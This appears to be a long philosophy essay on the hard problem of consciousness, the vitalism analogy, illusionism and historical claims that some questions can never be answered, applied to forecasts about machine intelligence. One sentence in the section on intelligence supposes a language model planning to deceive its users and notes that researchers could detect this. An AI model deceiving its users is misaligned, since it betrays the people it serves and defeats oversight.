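Nagel used the bat to show why he thought experience was different from other things scientists study. A zoologist could learn everything about how a bat's sonar works and still not know what it is like for the bat to use it. Scientists usually make progress by moving away from how things appear to a particular observer. They understood lightning better once they described it as an electric current, which a blind physicist could study as well as a sighted one. Doing the same with experience seems to lead away from the subject, because how things appear to the observer is what needs explaining. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true, not that it is false.

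### Functions and experience

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, turned this worry into a distinction between two kinds of problem. His "easy" problems concern what the mind does, including how people tell stimuli apart, combine information, report on their own mental states, direct their attention and control their behaviour. They are only relatively easy, since Chalmers expects the details to take a century or two of difficult work. But scientists know what sort of answer to look for, because they can explain a function by finding a mechanism that performs it.

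The hard problem is to explain why performing these functions comes with experience. A machine and a person can both separate red apples from green ones, but red also looks a certain way to the person. Chalmers argues that explaining the sorting does not explain why it does. By contrast, once biologists had found that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, nobody could sensibly ask why it was also a gene, because being a gene means doing that job.

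LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, illustrates the difference by comparing digestion with pain. Suppose a chemist knows how food reacts in a stomach to produce substances that the body's cells can use. If those reactions happen there, digestion happens. A stomach that met all the conditions but digested nothing would show that the chemist had some law wrong. Now suppose that pain always accompanies the firing of certain nerve fibres, until a doctor meets a wounded soldier whose fibres fire normally but who tastes beer instead of feeling pain. Scientists would have to revise the link between firing and feeling, but they could keep every law about how nerves fire.

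Chalmers applied the distinction to Crick and Koch's hypothesis about brain cells that fire together. If correct, it might explain how the brain binds an object's colour and shape together, but not why the combined information is experienced at all. Koch came close to admitting this in a 1992 interview that Chalmers quotes, where he suggested leaving subjective feelings aside because "they may not have a scientific solution". Chalmers has the same objection to the idea that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, since this doesn't explain why broadcasting should produce experience.

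Chalmers allows that experience may have a function, and that explaining some function might happen to give scientists the insight they need to explain experience. But he claims that nobody can say in advance which function, if explained, would also explain experience.

### Dennett's imaginary vitalist

In his 1996 reply *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a vitalist who talks to molecular biologists the way Chalmers talks to neuroscientists. This vitalist accepts that biologists will explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but calls these the easy problems and life itself the hard one. The vitalist claims to imagine something that did all these things but "wasn't, you know, alive". Dennett answers that the vitalist can't really imagine this, and that claiming to doesn't make it so. Life is nothing more than these activities,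 and Dennett thinks the same is true of consciousness.

Dennett also thinks that dividing the problems this way damages research. He imagines a neuroscientist called Crock who explains everything about vision except how the brain analyses and understands what the eyes take in. Crock postpones a problem he should have been solving piece by piece all along, and then finds what is left mysteriously difficult. Brain scientists once made the same mistake. Although the analysis begins in the retina, they treated vision as if the eyes sent a picture to a screen somewhere in the head, where understanding could begin.

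Chalmers had said that the hard problem was unlike the vitalist's because it was not about functions. Dennett replies that functions are what make consciousness seem remarkable. When he examines his own mind, he finds delight and dismay, sinking feelings of foreboding, an inability to keep more than a few things in mind at once, and tears at the memory of someone who has died. He thinks these are all things that a mind does or is disposed to do. Without them, he says, nothing remains except "a weird conviction (in some people)" that there is something more.

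In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers answered that this list leaves out the most obvious items, such as the visual field and the feeling of an emotion. It also isn't clear that foreboding and delight are purely matters of function, which is the point in dispute. Even if the subtraction worked, experience might need functions without consisting of them. Chalmers borrows an analogy from Gregg Rosenberg. If you take away a colour's hue, perhaps nothing worth calling a colour remains, but a colour is more than its hue because it also has brightness and saturation.

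Dennett had also demanded independent evidence for experience. Physicists had such evidence when they added mass and charge to their list of basic properties, he argued, whereas Chalmers wanted to add experience because of a belief in it. Dennett compared this to adding cuteness to physics because some things are just plain cute. Chalmers replied that experience is one of the things a theory has to explain, so nobody postulates it to explain something else.

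At this point the two sides can do little to persuade each other. Chalmers concedes that his arguments take experience for granted, and that Dennett rejects this starting point. Valerie Hardcastle writes in *The Why of Consciousness* that materialists like herself have "total and absolute faith" that science will explain consciousness as it has explained other supposed mysteries, and that she has nothing to say that would convert a sceptic. She imagines someone who accepts all of chemistry but still asks why water is H2O and not something else, a person no further chemistry would satisfy.

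Hardcastle suggests that the question sounds silly for water and serious for consciousness because chemists can fit the identity of water and H2O into a vast body of knowledge about atoms and molecules, while nobody yet has comparable knowledge about brains. If so, consciousness might seem less strange as neuroscience advances. That is possible, but it is a prediction about how people will feel about the question, and Chalmers would say that losing interest in a question is different from answering it.

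### What real vitalists doubted

Chalmers's more historical reply is that no real vitalist ever accepted an explanation of all life's functions and then asked why life accompanied them, as Dennett's imaginary vitalist does. Real vitalists wanted to know how a mere physical system could reproduce, develop and maintain itself, and they had nothing left to ask once biologists had shown how. Chalmers says it is "no accident" that Dennett had to imagine his vitalist.

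Chalmers makes a different point about heat and light, which Patricia and Paul Churchland had used in the same way. People can feel that the molecular theory of heat leaves something out, but the missing thing is the sensation of hotness. Paul Churchland had imagined a nineteenth-century philosopher who thought that electromagnetism could never explain light, because one can conceive of a dark universe with all the same waves. Chalmers answers that such a universe makes sense only if nobody in it sees anything. The example therefore depends on visual experience, so it can't show that worries about experience are confused.

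The claim about vitalists can be checked against historical evidence. Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, argues that Dennett's analogy has merit after all and that Chalmers's argument deserves scepticism. The best evidence for this comes from Nehemiah Grew, an English botanist who argued in print in 1701 that no body can be alive simply because it is a body.

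In Szántó's account, Grew considers four ways in which life might come from matter. Matter might be made finer, organised or set in motion, or it might simply have life as one of its properties. Grew argues that making dead matter finer only divides it into smaller pieces of dead matter. Organising or moving it can't produce life either, because changes of size, shape and position can't add up to something so different in kind. If they could, a heap of sand would be slightly alive. And if matter could simply receive life as it receives motion, every atom could be alive. Grew concludes that life belongs to a separate, non-bodily substance.

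On Grew's view, a body could have every part in place and moving properly and still not be alive. This is much closer to Dennett's imaginary vitalist than Chalmers allows. Grew also distinguished life from consciousness, since he says that without the vital substance nothing could live, "much less" sense or think. He treated life as a basic feature of that substance that needed no further analysis, much as Chalmers proposes to take experience as a basic feature of the world.

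But Grew doesn't match Dennett's vitalist completely. In *Vitalism and teleology in the natural philosophy of Nehemiah Grew (1641–1712)*, Garrett (2003) says that Grew thought a vital principle was needed to direct matter towards its ends. Without it, a body would presumably not grow or repair itself as living things do. Dennett's vitalist grants that ordinary matter can do all of this, but thinks that life itself still needs explaining. Grew granted that ordinary matter could have the structure of a living thing, but not that it could perform the functions. He therefore remains a counterexample to the claim that vitalists saw nothing to explain beyond organised matter, but not to the claim that they were worried about functions. Chalmers also said only that one would struggle to find "a substantial body of people" who disagreed with him, so Grew alone doesn't refute him.

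Grew was sure that no arrangement of parts could amount to life, and he thought it absurd that life might come in degrees. Biologists now accept that life does consist in the arrangement and activity of parts, and they recognise borderline cases such as viruses. Anyone who is equally sure that no arrangement of nerve cells could amount to experience should therefore be a little less sure. How much less depends on whether people know their own experience in a way that Grew didn't know life. Chalmers thinks they do, because people observe only the structure and behaviour of things outside themselves but are directly acquainted with their own experience.

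### The part of vitalism that nobody refuted

LaPorte asks which of the vitalists' beliefs scientists actually overturned, a more useful question than whether vitalists resembled Chalmers. LaPorte argues against the philosopher John Searle, who had said of the puzzle about consciousness that "We've been in this situation before". Searle meant that the mystery of life had disappeared as people learned more about its mechanisms. LaPorte distinguishes seven beliefs that were called vitalism.

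| Vitalist belief | What became of it |
| --- | --- |
| Only living tissue can produce organic chemicals | Chemists refuted it by making such chemicals from inorganic materials. |
| Only a vital factor can regulate an organism's development | Biologists rejected it, many of them before they understood the mechanisms of development. |
| Living tissue depends on forces that occur nowhere else | Nobody found the forces. |
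| Consciousness belongs to an immaterial life spirit | Biologists stopped discussing it, but philosophers still do. |
| Free agency belongs to an immaterial life spirit | Philosophers still discuss it. |
| Biology cannot be reduced to chemistry and physics | Biologists and philosophers still disagree, partly about what "reduced" means. |
| Life is an emergent property | Many people still accept some version of it. |

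The first three beliefs were always open to ordinary tests. The German chemist Justus Liebig, for example, thought that digestion needed a vital force as well as chemical ones, but he considered it a force of nature like gravity. More research on what happens in the stomach could settle whether such a force exists, and nobody needed a new way of thinking to see how.

The fourth belief concerns Chalmers's hard problem, which research on mechanisms never settled. Vitalists appealed to consciousness until the end of the debate, and L. R. Wheeler was still using it as one of his main arguments in 1939. LaPorte adds that the meaning of "vitalism" later narrowed to cover only the discarded beliefs, which makes vitalism's defeat look more complete than it was.

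Vitalism, the advocates' favourite example, shows the same selection effect. The vitalists' question about consciousness dropped out of biology unanswered, so the defeat of vitalism seems to show that mechanism wins everywhere only if people count just the refuted parts as vitalism. LaPorte's evidence seems to damage the track-record argument more than Chalmers's claim about what vitalists wanted, because it doesn't depend on guessing what they were thinking. But it damages the argument only where experience is concerned, since the mechanists were right about development, digestion and the making of organic chemicals.

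The history of the word "life" gives Dennett some support. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* observes that biologists now understand the activities of living things well enough to remove any motive for vitalism, although they have never settled which of those activities make up life. Textbooks discuss the matter only briefly and in general terms in an early chapter. So a question that once seemed deep can lose its urgency without getting a precise answer. The question about experience may lose its urgency too, but it hasn't so far, even though neuroscientists have explained a good deal about attention, memory and perception.

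### What physicists set aside

Chalmers remarks in passing that physicists reasonably put off explaining the sensations of heat and light until there is a theory of consciousness. The philosophers Richard Swinburne and Philip Goff have each turned this observation into an argument about the whole history of science.

Swinburne argued in *The Existence of God* (1979) that physicists unified their subject by separating sensations from their causes. They could explain heat as the motion of molecules because they had stopped counting the feeling of warmth as part of heat and assigned it to the mind. Goff's *Galileo's Error* (2019) traces the practice to Galileo, who held that colours, tastes and smells exist only in the perceiver. That left size, shape and motion, which mathematics could describe. According to Goff, physics has succeeded since then because physicists put experience to one side,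 so its success is no evidence that it can explain experience.

If a bookkeeper balances a hundred accounts by moving their discrepancies into another called "miscellaneous", those balanced accounts are no reason to expect that the miscellaneous one will balance too. The argument would also explain why the history of solved mysteries could not settle the dispute between physicalists and dualists who make an exception only of consciousness.

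The argument is convincing for heat, light and sound, where there was a sensation to leave out. It has little bearing on heredity or the transmission of disease, where biologists found the parts responsible without having to leave out any sensation. These latter cases matter most for intelligence. Scientists have also returned to some of what Galileo set aside. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz and James Clerk Maxwell developed the theory that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor, which explains why three coloured lights in the right proportions can match nearly any colour. The theory predicts which colours will look the same to people but doesn't explain why they look like anything.

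In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll replies to Goff using what physicists know about the matter in brains. The Core Theory, his name for their theory of the known particles and forces, has passed tests in which colliding particles exchange up to 10¹¹ electron volts of energy. Chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10² electron volts, so physicists would have to be wrong by a factor of about a billion for the theory to fail there. Anyone who adds a mental ingredient to the world must say whether it changes what the particles do.

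Suppose consciousness does affect how matter behaves. One possibility is that an electron could be happy or sad, in addition to having its known physical properties. But extra states would change how often particles scatter off one another, and experiments rule that out. Another possibility is that the charges and masses of particles change slightly inside a conscious brain. Carroll can't rule this out completely, because most experiments involve only a few particles at a time, but no one has written down how such changes would work or how energy would be conserved. Nothing about a brain should make the theory break down, either. By the standards of particle physics, a brain is almost empty. If it were divided into cubes as wide as the electron's characteristic length, about two ten-billionths of a centimetre, there would be fewer than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

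Suppose, then, that the mental ingredient changes nothing. In that case there could be a world physically identical to ours in which nobody had any experience. Philosophers call the inhabitants zombies, and some of them argue against physicalism as follows:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

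Carroll points out that the zombie world contains a zombie Goff, who wrote every word of *Galileo's Error* and sincerely insists that he has experiences. If people would make the same claims with or without experience, their claims are poor evidence that they have it. But introspection was the reason for thinking that physics leaves something out, so Carroll calls the zombie argument self-undermining. He adds that if it is conceivable that consciousness is physical, the same reasoning shows that zombies are impossible. He doesn't expect either version of the argument to change anyone's mind.

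A follower of Goff can answer that the mental ingredient has effects without any change to physics. Physics describes how an electron behaves but not what it is in itself. Its inner nature may be a very simple kind of experience, which produces the behaviour that the equations describe. Carroll objects that this addition explains nothing about behaviour that the equations didn't already explain. That is true, but the addition was proposed to explain experience, so the two sides again disagree about what needs explaining.

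Carroll's reply makes it much less likely that neuroscientists will have to add new forces to their account of the brain. Like the physiologists' evidence for causal closure, it is based on studying matter, not on the record of solved mysteries. But it doesn't restore the inference that Swinburne and Goff attacked. Carroll thinks that talk of conscious states and of particles are two ways of describing the same thing, connected by rules that say which physical states correspond to which experiences. He grants that nobody can yet state those rules, and the dispute is about whether anyone could ever understand why they hold.

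### The illusionist's answer

Some philosophers, now usually called illusionists, reject the exclusion argument outright by denying that scientists left anything out. Dennett's remark about a weird conviction comes close to their view. They accept that people see, suffer and enjoy things, in the sense of reacting to them, remembering them and being changed by them. They deny that there is also a felt quality that no account of these functions could explain, and hold that there only seems to be one.

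If illusionists are right, the hard problem gives way to the problem of explaining why people believe in it. Beliefs affect what people say and do, so this is an easy problem in Chalmers's sense, and the record of functional explanations applies to it. Carroll's zombie argument makes illusionism more attractive. A zombie Goff must have some physical cause for writing about experience, and the same cause operates in the real Goff. Once neuroscientists find that cause, they will have explained why people write books about experience.

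But explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. Neuroscientists may one day explain in detail why people believe they have hands. The illusionist needs a further reason to think that people would believe in felt qualities whether or not the belief was true. Closure of the physical provides one if those qualities are separate from anything physical, but not if they are physical states that people have yet to understand. Many people also find illusionism incredible when they consider toothache, because the pain itself seems bad, rather than the belief that one has it. LaPorte, who takes conscious experience for granted, says that refusing to recognise it would be harder to accept than refusing to recognise life.

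Whether the history of science supports a forecast that someone will explain experience therefore depends on the philosophical question of whether experience consists of functions. If it does, it is like heredity and digestion, and the forecast is reasonable. Otherwise, scientists have no earlier success of the right kind to cite.

### What this means for intelligence

This dispute barely affects the forecast about intelligence. Prediction, steering, learning, memory, language and the control of behaviour are all functions, and Chalmers says there is "every reason to believe" that scientists will explain functions like these. So Chalmers, the philosopher best known for saying that consciousness is an exception to the pattern, accepts the first conclusion, that natural intelligence will be explained, provided that "intelligence" means what the argument's advocates say it means. Writers obscure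 this agreement when they use "the mind" for both intelligence and experience.

The second conclusion, that machines will reach and pass the human level, is also a claim about performance. A chess program wins whether or not there is anything it is like to be one. Someone who accepts the zombie argument even has a reason to find capable machines easier to accept, because a zombie is a being that does everything a person does without experience. (This gives engineers no help in building one. That zombies are conceivable shows nothing about what people can make out of silicon.)

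The hard problem limits what the third conclusion could include. If interpretability researchers could trace every step by which a language model produces the sentence "I feel sad", predict when it would appear, and change it at will, they would have a full functional explanation of the sentence. On Chalmers's view, this would leave open whether the model felt anything, and no further detail about its parameters would settle the question. An illusionist would say that the explanation was complete, and that any remaining question was about how much the model's workings resemble those of a creature that suffers. On either view, researchers could still find out whether the model was planning to deceive its users.

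Experience may still matter a great deal for other reasons. If a machine can suffer, people may owe it something. But the forecast that machines will be able to do what people do does not include a claim that they will feel what people feel, so evidence against machine feeling is not evidence against that forecast.

### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Some people think intelligence can't be separated from consciousness. They hold that nothing really understands a sentence or a proof unless it is conscious, so a machine without experience could never be intelligent, however well it performed.

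This may be a claim about the word "understand". If understanding means consciously grasping something, then an unconscious machine understands nothing, but that doesn't imply it will fail at any task. It could diagnose illnesses and design reactors without understanding them in this sense, and those who warn about such machines would have the same grounds for worry. Advocates of the second conclusion could stop using the word "understand" without changing their forecast.

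The view threatens the forecast only if it implies that there is some task an unconscious machine can't do. Its defenders would then have to identify the task and show that the machine fails because it lacks experience. The second step is difficult because machines fail for many reasons. For example, a program that can't follow a long story may have too little memory, and engineers can give it more.

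Studies of people provide some evidence on each side. Hardcastle points out that people process a great deal of information unconsciously, and that psychologists have repeatedly found that words and pictures can affect people who do not notice them. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess where a light is far more often than chance would allow. On the other hand, they rarely use this information unless someone asks them to guess. Perhaps conscious sight lets people act on what is in front of them without prompting. Or perhaps the injury removes both the experience and a separate process that guides action, in which case the experience itself may have contributed nothing.

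Machines have also done things that once seemed to require understanding. When an AI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, either it was conscious or that piece of mathematics did not require consciousness. Neither possibility contradicts the forecast. Someone who disagrees could say that other tasks do require consciousness, but this would not be very convincing unless they named those tasks before machines performed them.

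Causal closure makes it hard to see how any task could require consciousness. If every movement of a mathematician's hand has a fully physical cause, her experience can contribute to writing a proof only through physical events in her brain. A machine in which other physical events played the same causal role would write the same proof. Anyone who disagrees would have to show that only a conscious system can fill that role, perhaps because any system organised in the right way would become conscious.

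Even if understanding requires consciousness, that would not keep machines below the human level. Chalmers himself argues that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of. If he is right, a machine with the same organisation as a human brain would have both consciousness and understanding. An argument against machine intelligence based on the need for consciousness would also have to show that machines cannot be conscious. The hard problem gives no reason to believe that, because brains are conscious even though nobody can explain why.

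## Claims that some questions can never be answered

Several thinkers have claimed that nobody will ever explain why brains are conscious, and others have said the same about other questions. If most such predictions had failed, that would be some reason to distrust the next one, although a list of famous failed predictions is subject to the same selection effect as a list of solved mysteries.

### The chemistry of the stars

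In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers might learn the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars, but "we would never know how to study by any means their chemical composition". He thought their temperatures would stay hidden too. His reason, quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction*, was that people can learn about the stars only what comes down to "simple visual observations". This was nearly right, since for the next hundred years astronomers learned about the stars almost entirely from their light, but Comte wrongly assumed that light carries no chemical information.

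The first clues that starlight can show what stars are made of were already in print when Comte denied it, as Hearnshaw (2010) points out in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*. In 1814 and 1823 Joseph Fraunhofer had spread sunlight and starlight into spectra and found dark lines at particular wavelengths. In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff showed that he was wrong by working out what the lines meant. Two of the Sun's dark lines matched the bright lines that glowing sodium produces in a laboratory, so the Sun's outer layers had to contain sodium, which absorbed light of those wavelengths. Kirchhoff soon identified iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium as well. In 1864 William Huggins and William Miller described the spectra of some fifty stars.

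These astronomers could tell which elements a star contained but not how much of each. The strength of a spectral line depends on the temperature and pressure of the gas and the number of atoms. Even with modern methods, an error of 100 degrees in a star's temperature can make the estimate of its iron wrong by about half. Astronomers therefore needed theories of the atom, of how atoms lose electrons, and of how light passes through hot gas, which nobody had in 1864.

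In 1925 Cecilia Payne estimated the amounts of 18 elements in stars and found far more hydrogen and helium than anything else. Henry Norris Russell, who reviewed her work, suggested that she call the figure for hydrogen "almost certainly not real". Four years later he reached the same result for the Sun. According to Hearnshaw, astronomers could not give a full picture of the composition of stars until the 1940s.

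It took scientists about 25 years to refute Comte on which elements the stars contain, and about a century to refute him on how much of each. In 1900, someone could fairly have said either that scientists had solved the mystery or that they had barely started. People may disagree in the same way about when scientists have explained intelligence.

### Seven riddles

Comte argued from the methods he knew, while the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond tried to show that some questions are beyond every possible method. He made this argument in a lecture in Leipzig in 1872, and *Ignoramos et ignorabimus* is an English version of it.

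Du Bois-Reymond took explaining something to mean reducing it to the motions of atoms. He borrowed from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace an imaginary mind that knows the position and motion of every atom and can calculate everything that follows. This mind would understand a muscle or a gland completely. It could also watch the atoms of a person's brain while that person did arithmetic or felt a toothache. But it would find only matter in motion, and du Bois-Reymond thought it inconceivable that atoms of carbon, hydrogen and so on should care how they lie and move. He concluded that scientists must say *ignorabimus*, Latin for "we shall not know", about consciousness and about the nature of matter and force.

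According to this argument, the human mind is at best a faint copy of the mind Laplace imagined, so people will never answer a question that would baffle that mind. The argument doesn't rely on past failures. The biologist Ernst Haeckel objected that people might evolve better brains. Du Bois-Reymond replied that a better brain would still fall short of Laplace's imagined mind, and that the Earth would probably become uninhabitable before Haeckel's prediction came true. His reply is in *Über die Grenzen des Naturerkennens*, a book that contains the 1872 lecture and a second one from 1880.

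In an 1880 lecture, Emil du Bois-Reymond listed seven riddles. He called a riddle "transcendent" if it seemed insoluble even after the ones before it had been solved.

| Riddle | His verdict in 1880 |
| --- | --- |
| The nature of matter and force | Insoluble |
| The origin of motion | Insoluble |
| The origin of life | Soluble, because it only requires atoms to come together in the right arrangement and motion |
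| The apparent purpose in nature | Soluble for now, thanks to Darwin's theory of natural selection |
| The origin of simple sensation | Insoluble |
| Rational thought and the origin of language | Soluble, once sensation is given |
| Free will | Insoluble, unless one decides that freedom is an illusion |

Schnaiter and Kofler count four insoluble riddles in *The Ignorabimus-Paradigm and Its Relevance for Contemporary Science*, but that number is correct only for people who believe in free will.

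Du Bois-Reymond thought that nobody could explain any conscious process from atoms alone, including reasoning as people experience it. But he considered the step from sensation to reasoning an ordinary problem, which would probably require only memory and the ability to generalise. If intelligence means performing tasks, scientists do not have to explain sensation to explain intelligence, and his argument gives no reason to think they will fail. He even looked forward to seeing how the brain solves a problem in arithmetic "after the manner of a calculating-machine".

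He also thought that someone could build a mind without being able to explain it. In his example, someone with Laplace's knowledge and enough skill assembles a copy of Julius Caesar, atom by atom, as he stood at the Rubicon. The copy would have Caesar's memories and ambitions, but its maker would still not understand how it thought.

The argument's weak point is its definition of explanation. If explaining a thing means describing how its atoms move, an explanation can describe only motion, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. Physicists have since dropped this definition, because fields and quantum states are not moving atoms. The argument also relies on what its author could conceive, as Nehemiah Grew's argument about life did.

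As forecasts, his verdicts have held up fairly well. Biologists now accept natural selection, and nobody has explained sensation. But however long a forecast of "never" has held, it could still fail, so the fact that it hasn't failed yet is weak evidence. If solvable mysteries have a half-life of 100 years, about a third of those open in 1872 would still be open now.

### Limits that mathematicians proved

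The mathematician David Hilbert spent thirty years arguing against the *ignorabimus*. In 1900 he told a congress in Paris that it must be possible to settle every definite mathematical problem, either by answering it or by proving that no answer of the required kind exists. He said that every mathematician shared this conviction but nobody had proved it. In September 1930, in his home city of Königsberg, he extended the claim to science in general. According to the Mathematical Association of America, he chose to speak to the same scientific society that had heard the 1872 lecture. He ended with the words "Wir müssen wissen, wir werden wissen" ("We must know, we shall know").

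In the translation in the University of Seville's *Comte and Hilbert*, Hilbert said that Comte had failed to find an unsolvable problem because "such a thing does not exist". This is a poor induction from one mistaken example, which shows only that Comte chose badly.

The day before Hilbert's speech, at another meeting in the same city, the 24-year-old logician Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem. It applies to any system of axioms that is free of contradictions, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and able to be listed by a mechanical procedure. Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that statements about what the system can prove became statements about whole numbers. He constructed a statement, G, which is true exactly when the system cannot prove G. If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, which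 would be a contradiction. A system without contradictions therefore can't prove G, so G is true. His second theorem shows that such a system can't prove its own freedom from contradiction either.

In a related result from 1936, Alan Turing proved that no computer program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could write another program, D, which reads the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When D is run on its own text, it runs forever if H reports that it will stop, and it stops if H reports that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct.

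These theorems are narrower than people often suppose. Gödel ruled out a single system of axioms that settles every question of arithmetic, which Hilbert's programme for the foundations of mathematics required. He did not identify a truth that nobody can ever know. Mathematicians can add G as a new axiom, which makes it provable, although the stronger system will have an unprovable statement of its own. Turing ruled out a program that correctly determines, for every program, whether it stops. People can still work out whether a particular program stops, and often do.

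The University of Seville describes Gödel's work as a death blow to Hilbert's slogan. That is true of Hilbert's programme but too strong for his claim of 1900, because he counted a proof of impossibility as a settlement. One of the problems he set that year asked for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists, which is an answer Hilbert had allowed for. Neither Gödel's work nor Matiyasevich's theorem bears on whether chemists or physiologists will succeed.

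Neither theorem prevents scientists from explaining the brain, since they need to understand only one kind of system, not every possible one. (Roger Penrose instead uses Gödel's theorem to argue that no computer could do what human mathematicians do.) Gödel and Turing could prove that certain limits exist because mathematicians had defined exactly what counted as a proof or a procedure. Nobody has defined "an explanation of the mind" that precisely, so anyone who says that people will never have one is making a prediction.

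### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the best-known recent forecast of this kind in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* The paper relies on Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which are beyond them. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. In one of Chomsky's examples, a rat can learn many mazes but not one where it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction, which is an easy problem for people. Chomsky saw no reason why people should be the only animals without mysteries.

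McGinn defines closure in terms of concepts. A type of mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't produce a concept of that property. The property may be perfectly real and natural, as electrons are even though monkeys can't conceive of them. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
2. People could arrive at a concept of this property only by examining their own consciousness or by studying the brain.
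3. Examining consciousness will not give them the concept.
4. Studying the brain will not give it to them either.
5. So human minds are closed to the property that explains consciousness.

He supports the first premise by comparing consciousness with life. Living things came from lifeless matter, so some natural explanation must exist, whether or not anyone can find it. Denying that consciousness also has a natural explanation would mean accepting a miracle. For the third premise, he argues that introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Thinking harder about the concept of pain does not help, just as biologists could not have explained life by thinking about the word "life". He supports the fourth premise by arguing that the senses present the brain as an object in space, and that scientists who theorise about such objects introduce only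 more things of the same general kind.

Another argument is that people can never fully understand how a bat's brain produces its experiences. That would require knowing what those experiences are like, and people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves. This seems right if a complete theory has to include such concepts. But people do have concepts of human experience, so the argument doesn't show that human consciousness can't be explained.

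McGinn considers his conclusion reassuring. He reasons that if people are unable to understand the answer, their sense of an eerie mystery comes from their own limits, and nothing miraculous happens in the brain. A decade later, in Closer To Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*, he still describes the bond between mind and brain as something "human intelligence will never unravel".

The fourth premise looks the weakest. Mathematics helped physicists reach the concepts of curved spacetime and quantum states, though nobody perceives either and neither is much like anything people do perceive. A defender of closure could answer that physicists needed these concepts to explain physical measurements, whereas nobody needs a concept that explains experience to explain measurements of the brain. This is Chalmers's objection again, and it has the same limit, because scientists explaining those measurements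 do have to look for whatever makes people talk, plan and remember.

### Whether the ability to ask is a reason for hope

One reply to claims that a question can never be answered is that if we can state it, we have some reason to expect an answer. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave an extreme version, which Schnaiter and Kofler quote: "If a question can be put at all, then it can also be answered." The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who admired him, declared in 1929 that in the scientific view of the world, no riddle is unsolvable.

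The extreme version is false if an answer means a general method. The question "Which programs eventually stop?" is clear, but Turing proved that no procedure answers it in every case. McGinn gives a different counterexample, a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as David Hume thought human ideas were. The creature could watch water freeze and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never have the modern physics that explains freezing.

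A more modest version of the reply still holds. The monkeys that can't conceive of electrons don't wonder about the spectrum of hydrogen, so they are a poor model for people who have spent centuries on a question and have split it into parts. For thousands of years, people wondered why the Sun shines without having the concept of an atomic nucleus, which they needed for the answer and eventually acquired. This shows that people can ask a question long before they can answer it, and that they may be able to form a concept they currently lack.

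Another reply is that believers in closure generalise from a short history of failure. This is a little unfair to McGinn, who calls long failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive" and therefore offers the argument about concepts. But Vlerick and Boudry report that in his later work he treats closure as the best explanation of why certain problems continue to baffle people. If so, the length of the failure matters, and it isn't long enough to be strong evidence. People wondered about magnets for some 2,500 years before Werner Heisenberg used quantum mechanics in 1928 to explain why iron can be magnetic. Anyone who had inferred closure after the first 2,400 years would have been wrong. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, likewise complains that the thesis fits badly with intellectual history, and considers it an intuition, not an argument.

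Vlerick and Boudry make a more interesting objection. They separate two meanings of "understand". In one, a person understands something by having an accurate theory of it. In the other, the person finds the theory intuitive. Closure in the first sense means that people cannot produce the true theory at all, and in the second that they could produce it but it would never make sense to them. They argue that McGinn needs the first but gives evidence only for the second, such as the feeling that the head "spins" at the thought of consciousness arising from matter. Quantum mechanics shows that the two can come apart, since physicists calculate with it extremely accurately while disagreeing about what it means. (Chomsky tells a similar story about Newton's gravity.)

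The objection works against the passages about spinning heads. It works less well against the 1989 argument, which is about whether people can form a concept, not how they feel. Vlerick and Boudry mention a more specific argument from 1993, that people understand things by breaking them into elements and finding laws for how the elements combine, and that conscious states don't arise from parts of the brain in this way. Whether or not it holds for consciousness, the argument is a reason for optimism about explaining intelligence. Scientists explain prediction, memory and planning by breaking systems into parts, so if human minds are good at that kind of thinking, they should be able to answer questions about these abilities.

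According to McGinn, Chomsky suggests that the causes of behaviour might be permanently mysterious to human investigators. This would directly affect the first conclusion, because an explanation of intelligence has to cover why people do what they do. But no test can distinguish a permanent mystery from an unsolved problem in advance, and in 1890 the source of the Sun's energy could have been taken for either.

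### When pessimists were reasonable

Some pessimists were wrong but had good reasons. Yudkowsky's *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, asks readers for examples. To qualify, a pessimist must have had the better argument given what was known at the time, so that even a smarter scientist could not have foreseen the error. Yudkowsky suggests excluding technologies that took more than about seventy years to arrive, since pessimists about them were not really wrong.

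Yudkowsky could think of only two possible examples of estimates that later looked wrong but were reasonable when made. One was Enrico Fermi's estimate that there was a 10% chance nuclear weapons were possible. A low figure was sensible because every route to them may have depended on the small amount of uranium-235 that happens to exist on Earth. The other was Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age, which followed from the physics he knew.

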